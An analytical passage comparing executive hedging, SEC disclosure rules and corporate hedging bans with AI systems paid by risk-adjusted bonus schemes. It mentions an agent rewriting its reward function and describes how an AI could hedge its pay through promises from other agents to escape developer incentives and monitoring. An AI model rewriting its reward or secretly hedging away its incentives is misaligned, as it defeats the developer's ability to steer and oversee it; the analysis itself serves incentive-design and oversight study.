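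Insurance can also have a useful effect. A borrower that could repay 100 might claim that it can't and offer 70. If it knows that the lender is insured and will refuse a lower offer, it has a reason to pay in full. The agent that rewrote its reward function to bargain harder gained in the same way. But if the borrower really has only 90, the lender still refuses and the borrower goes bankrupt, which destroys 50 that the two sides could have shared.

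The example shows that the incentive can exist, but it doesn't show how often lenders act on it. A lender may hold back because it wants future business from the borrower or a reputation for being reasonable, and the seller of the swap may charge more if it expects the lender to be difficult.

Shareholders can also separate their votes from their financial interests. An investor who owns shares and swaps away their returns keeps the votes without the economic stake, as Bettis and colleagues explain, citing a 2007 discussion by Hu and Black. Investors can also hold an economic stake without the votes. Before a contest for votes at the railway company CSX, several hedge funds used swaps to build an economic stake above the 5% that normally triggers disclosure. They argued that they didn't have to reveal it because the swaps carried no votes.

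### Disclosure and bans

The main American rule on executive hedging, from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, requires disclosure. According to the law firm Cooley (2019), the legislative history says shareholders should know whether executives can arrange to be paid "even in the case that their firm does not perform".

In December 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires companies to describe, when shareholders elect directors, any policy on whether employees and directors may hedge the company's shares. A company without a policy must say so or state that it generally permits hedging. Most companies had to comply in financial years starting from July 2019, and smaller ones a year later.

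The economic analysis in the SEC's *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors* (2019) is neutral on whether companies should ban hedging. A hedge can weaken an executive's reason to raise the share price. But an executive with most of her wealth in one company may avoid risky investments that shareholders would like, and a hedge could make her more willing to approve them.

Officers and directors already had to report their hedges individually, but these reports were hard to interpret without knowing the company's hedging policy. The SEC notes that if no hedges were reported, it could be because the company banned them, nobody wanted one, or somebody had failed to report one. Bettis and colleagues add that insiders often disclosed hedges in footnotes, where investors could easily miss them.

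The SEC's proposed *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (November 2026) would drop a list of example topics, including hedging policies, for companies' discussion of executive pay. It does not list the section containing the 2018 rule among those it would amend.

Most large companies now ban hedging as well as disclosing their policies on it. In random samples of 100 companies each that had made filings in 2017, the SEC found that 97 S&P 500 companies disclosed a policy on hedging by top executives, but only 7 smaller reporting companies did. Nearly all the disclosed policies banned or restricted hedging. By 2024, according to Darmanin and colleagues, nearly 96% of S&P 500 companies and 85% of companies in the broader Russell 3000 index banned hedging by a wide group of people, without exceptions.

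Pressure from investors' advisers probably contributed. *Company Hedging Policies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes one adviser, Glass Lewis, as saying that hedging by executives "severs the alignment of interests" with shareholders. Under the other policy it quotes, any amount of hedging is grounds for voting against the responsible directors.

Gibson Dunn's *Survey of S&P 100 Insider Trading Policies in Year One* (2025) found that nearly all of the 100 companies' policies restricted hedging. Of the policies that did, 72% banned it for everyone they covered and 26% only for certain groups, typically directors and senior officers. Only 7% allowed exceptions with prior approval.

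These figures show what companies prohibit, but not whether executives comply or shareholders benefit. An executive can also hedge without trading in her company's shares, for example by using contracts on a stock index, much as the oil prospector used airline shares. A principal that looks only for deals in the agent's own reward would miss such a hedge.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

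Executives can buy hedges from banks because they have money and the banks can enforce the contracts. An AI system without money or legal standing would have much more trouble buying one. Garvey and Milbourn's evidence supports this, since less wealthy executives apparently had trouble hedging even a risk as common as the stock market. Paying AI systems would weaken this barrier, and an outsider who wanted a system to fail could offer it a hedge for free.

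Executives also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations. A company can't sue an AI system, and a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may have little reason to protect its reputation. But a developer can monitor a system more closely than a board can monitor an executive's private investments, and can test the system's response to a hedge many times under identical conditions. Monitoring helps only if the developer recognises the hedge, which may be a promise from another agent rather than a contract with a bank.

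Forethought compares risk-averse AI systems to hedge fund traders. Most traders are cautious with their own money, but their employers want them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money, so the employers design salaries and bonuses that make bolder trades worthwhile. Forethought suggests that developers could do the same with risk-averse AI systems.

Under the payment rule in Forethought's training proposal, an agent might get nothing for a return of zero, $60 for a return of 0.5 and $230 for a return of 1. This makes the agent risk-neutral about its return even though it is risk-averse about money. A scheme like this assumes that the agent can't hedge its bonus.

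If the system can hedge its pay at fair odds, it can turn a 30% chance of a return of 1, which pays $69 on average, into a certain $69. The hedge takes $161 on success and pays $69 on failure. The system prefers this to the $60 it would get for a sure return of 0.5, although the principal's average return falls from 0.5 to 0.3. It will pass up the sure return for any gamble with more than about a 26% chance of a return of 1. The payments rise steeply to overcome the system's caution, so they reward excessive risk-taking once a hedge removes the need for caution.

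A developer that paid its systems this way would need to ban hedging, as most large companies do for their executives. Forethought would already vet how systems spend their pay, but it would have to vet promises as well as purchases, because a system can make a hedge like this one without spending anything up front.
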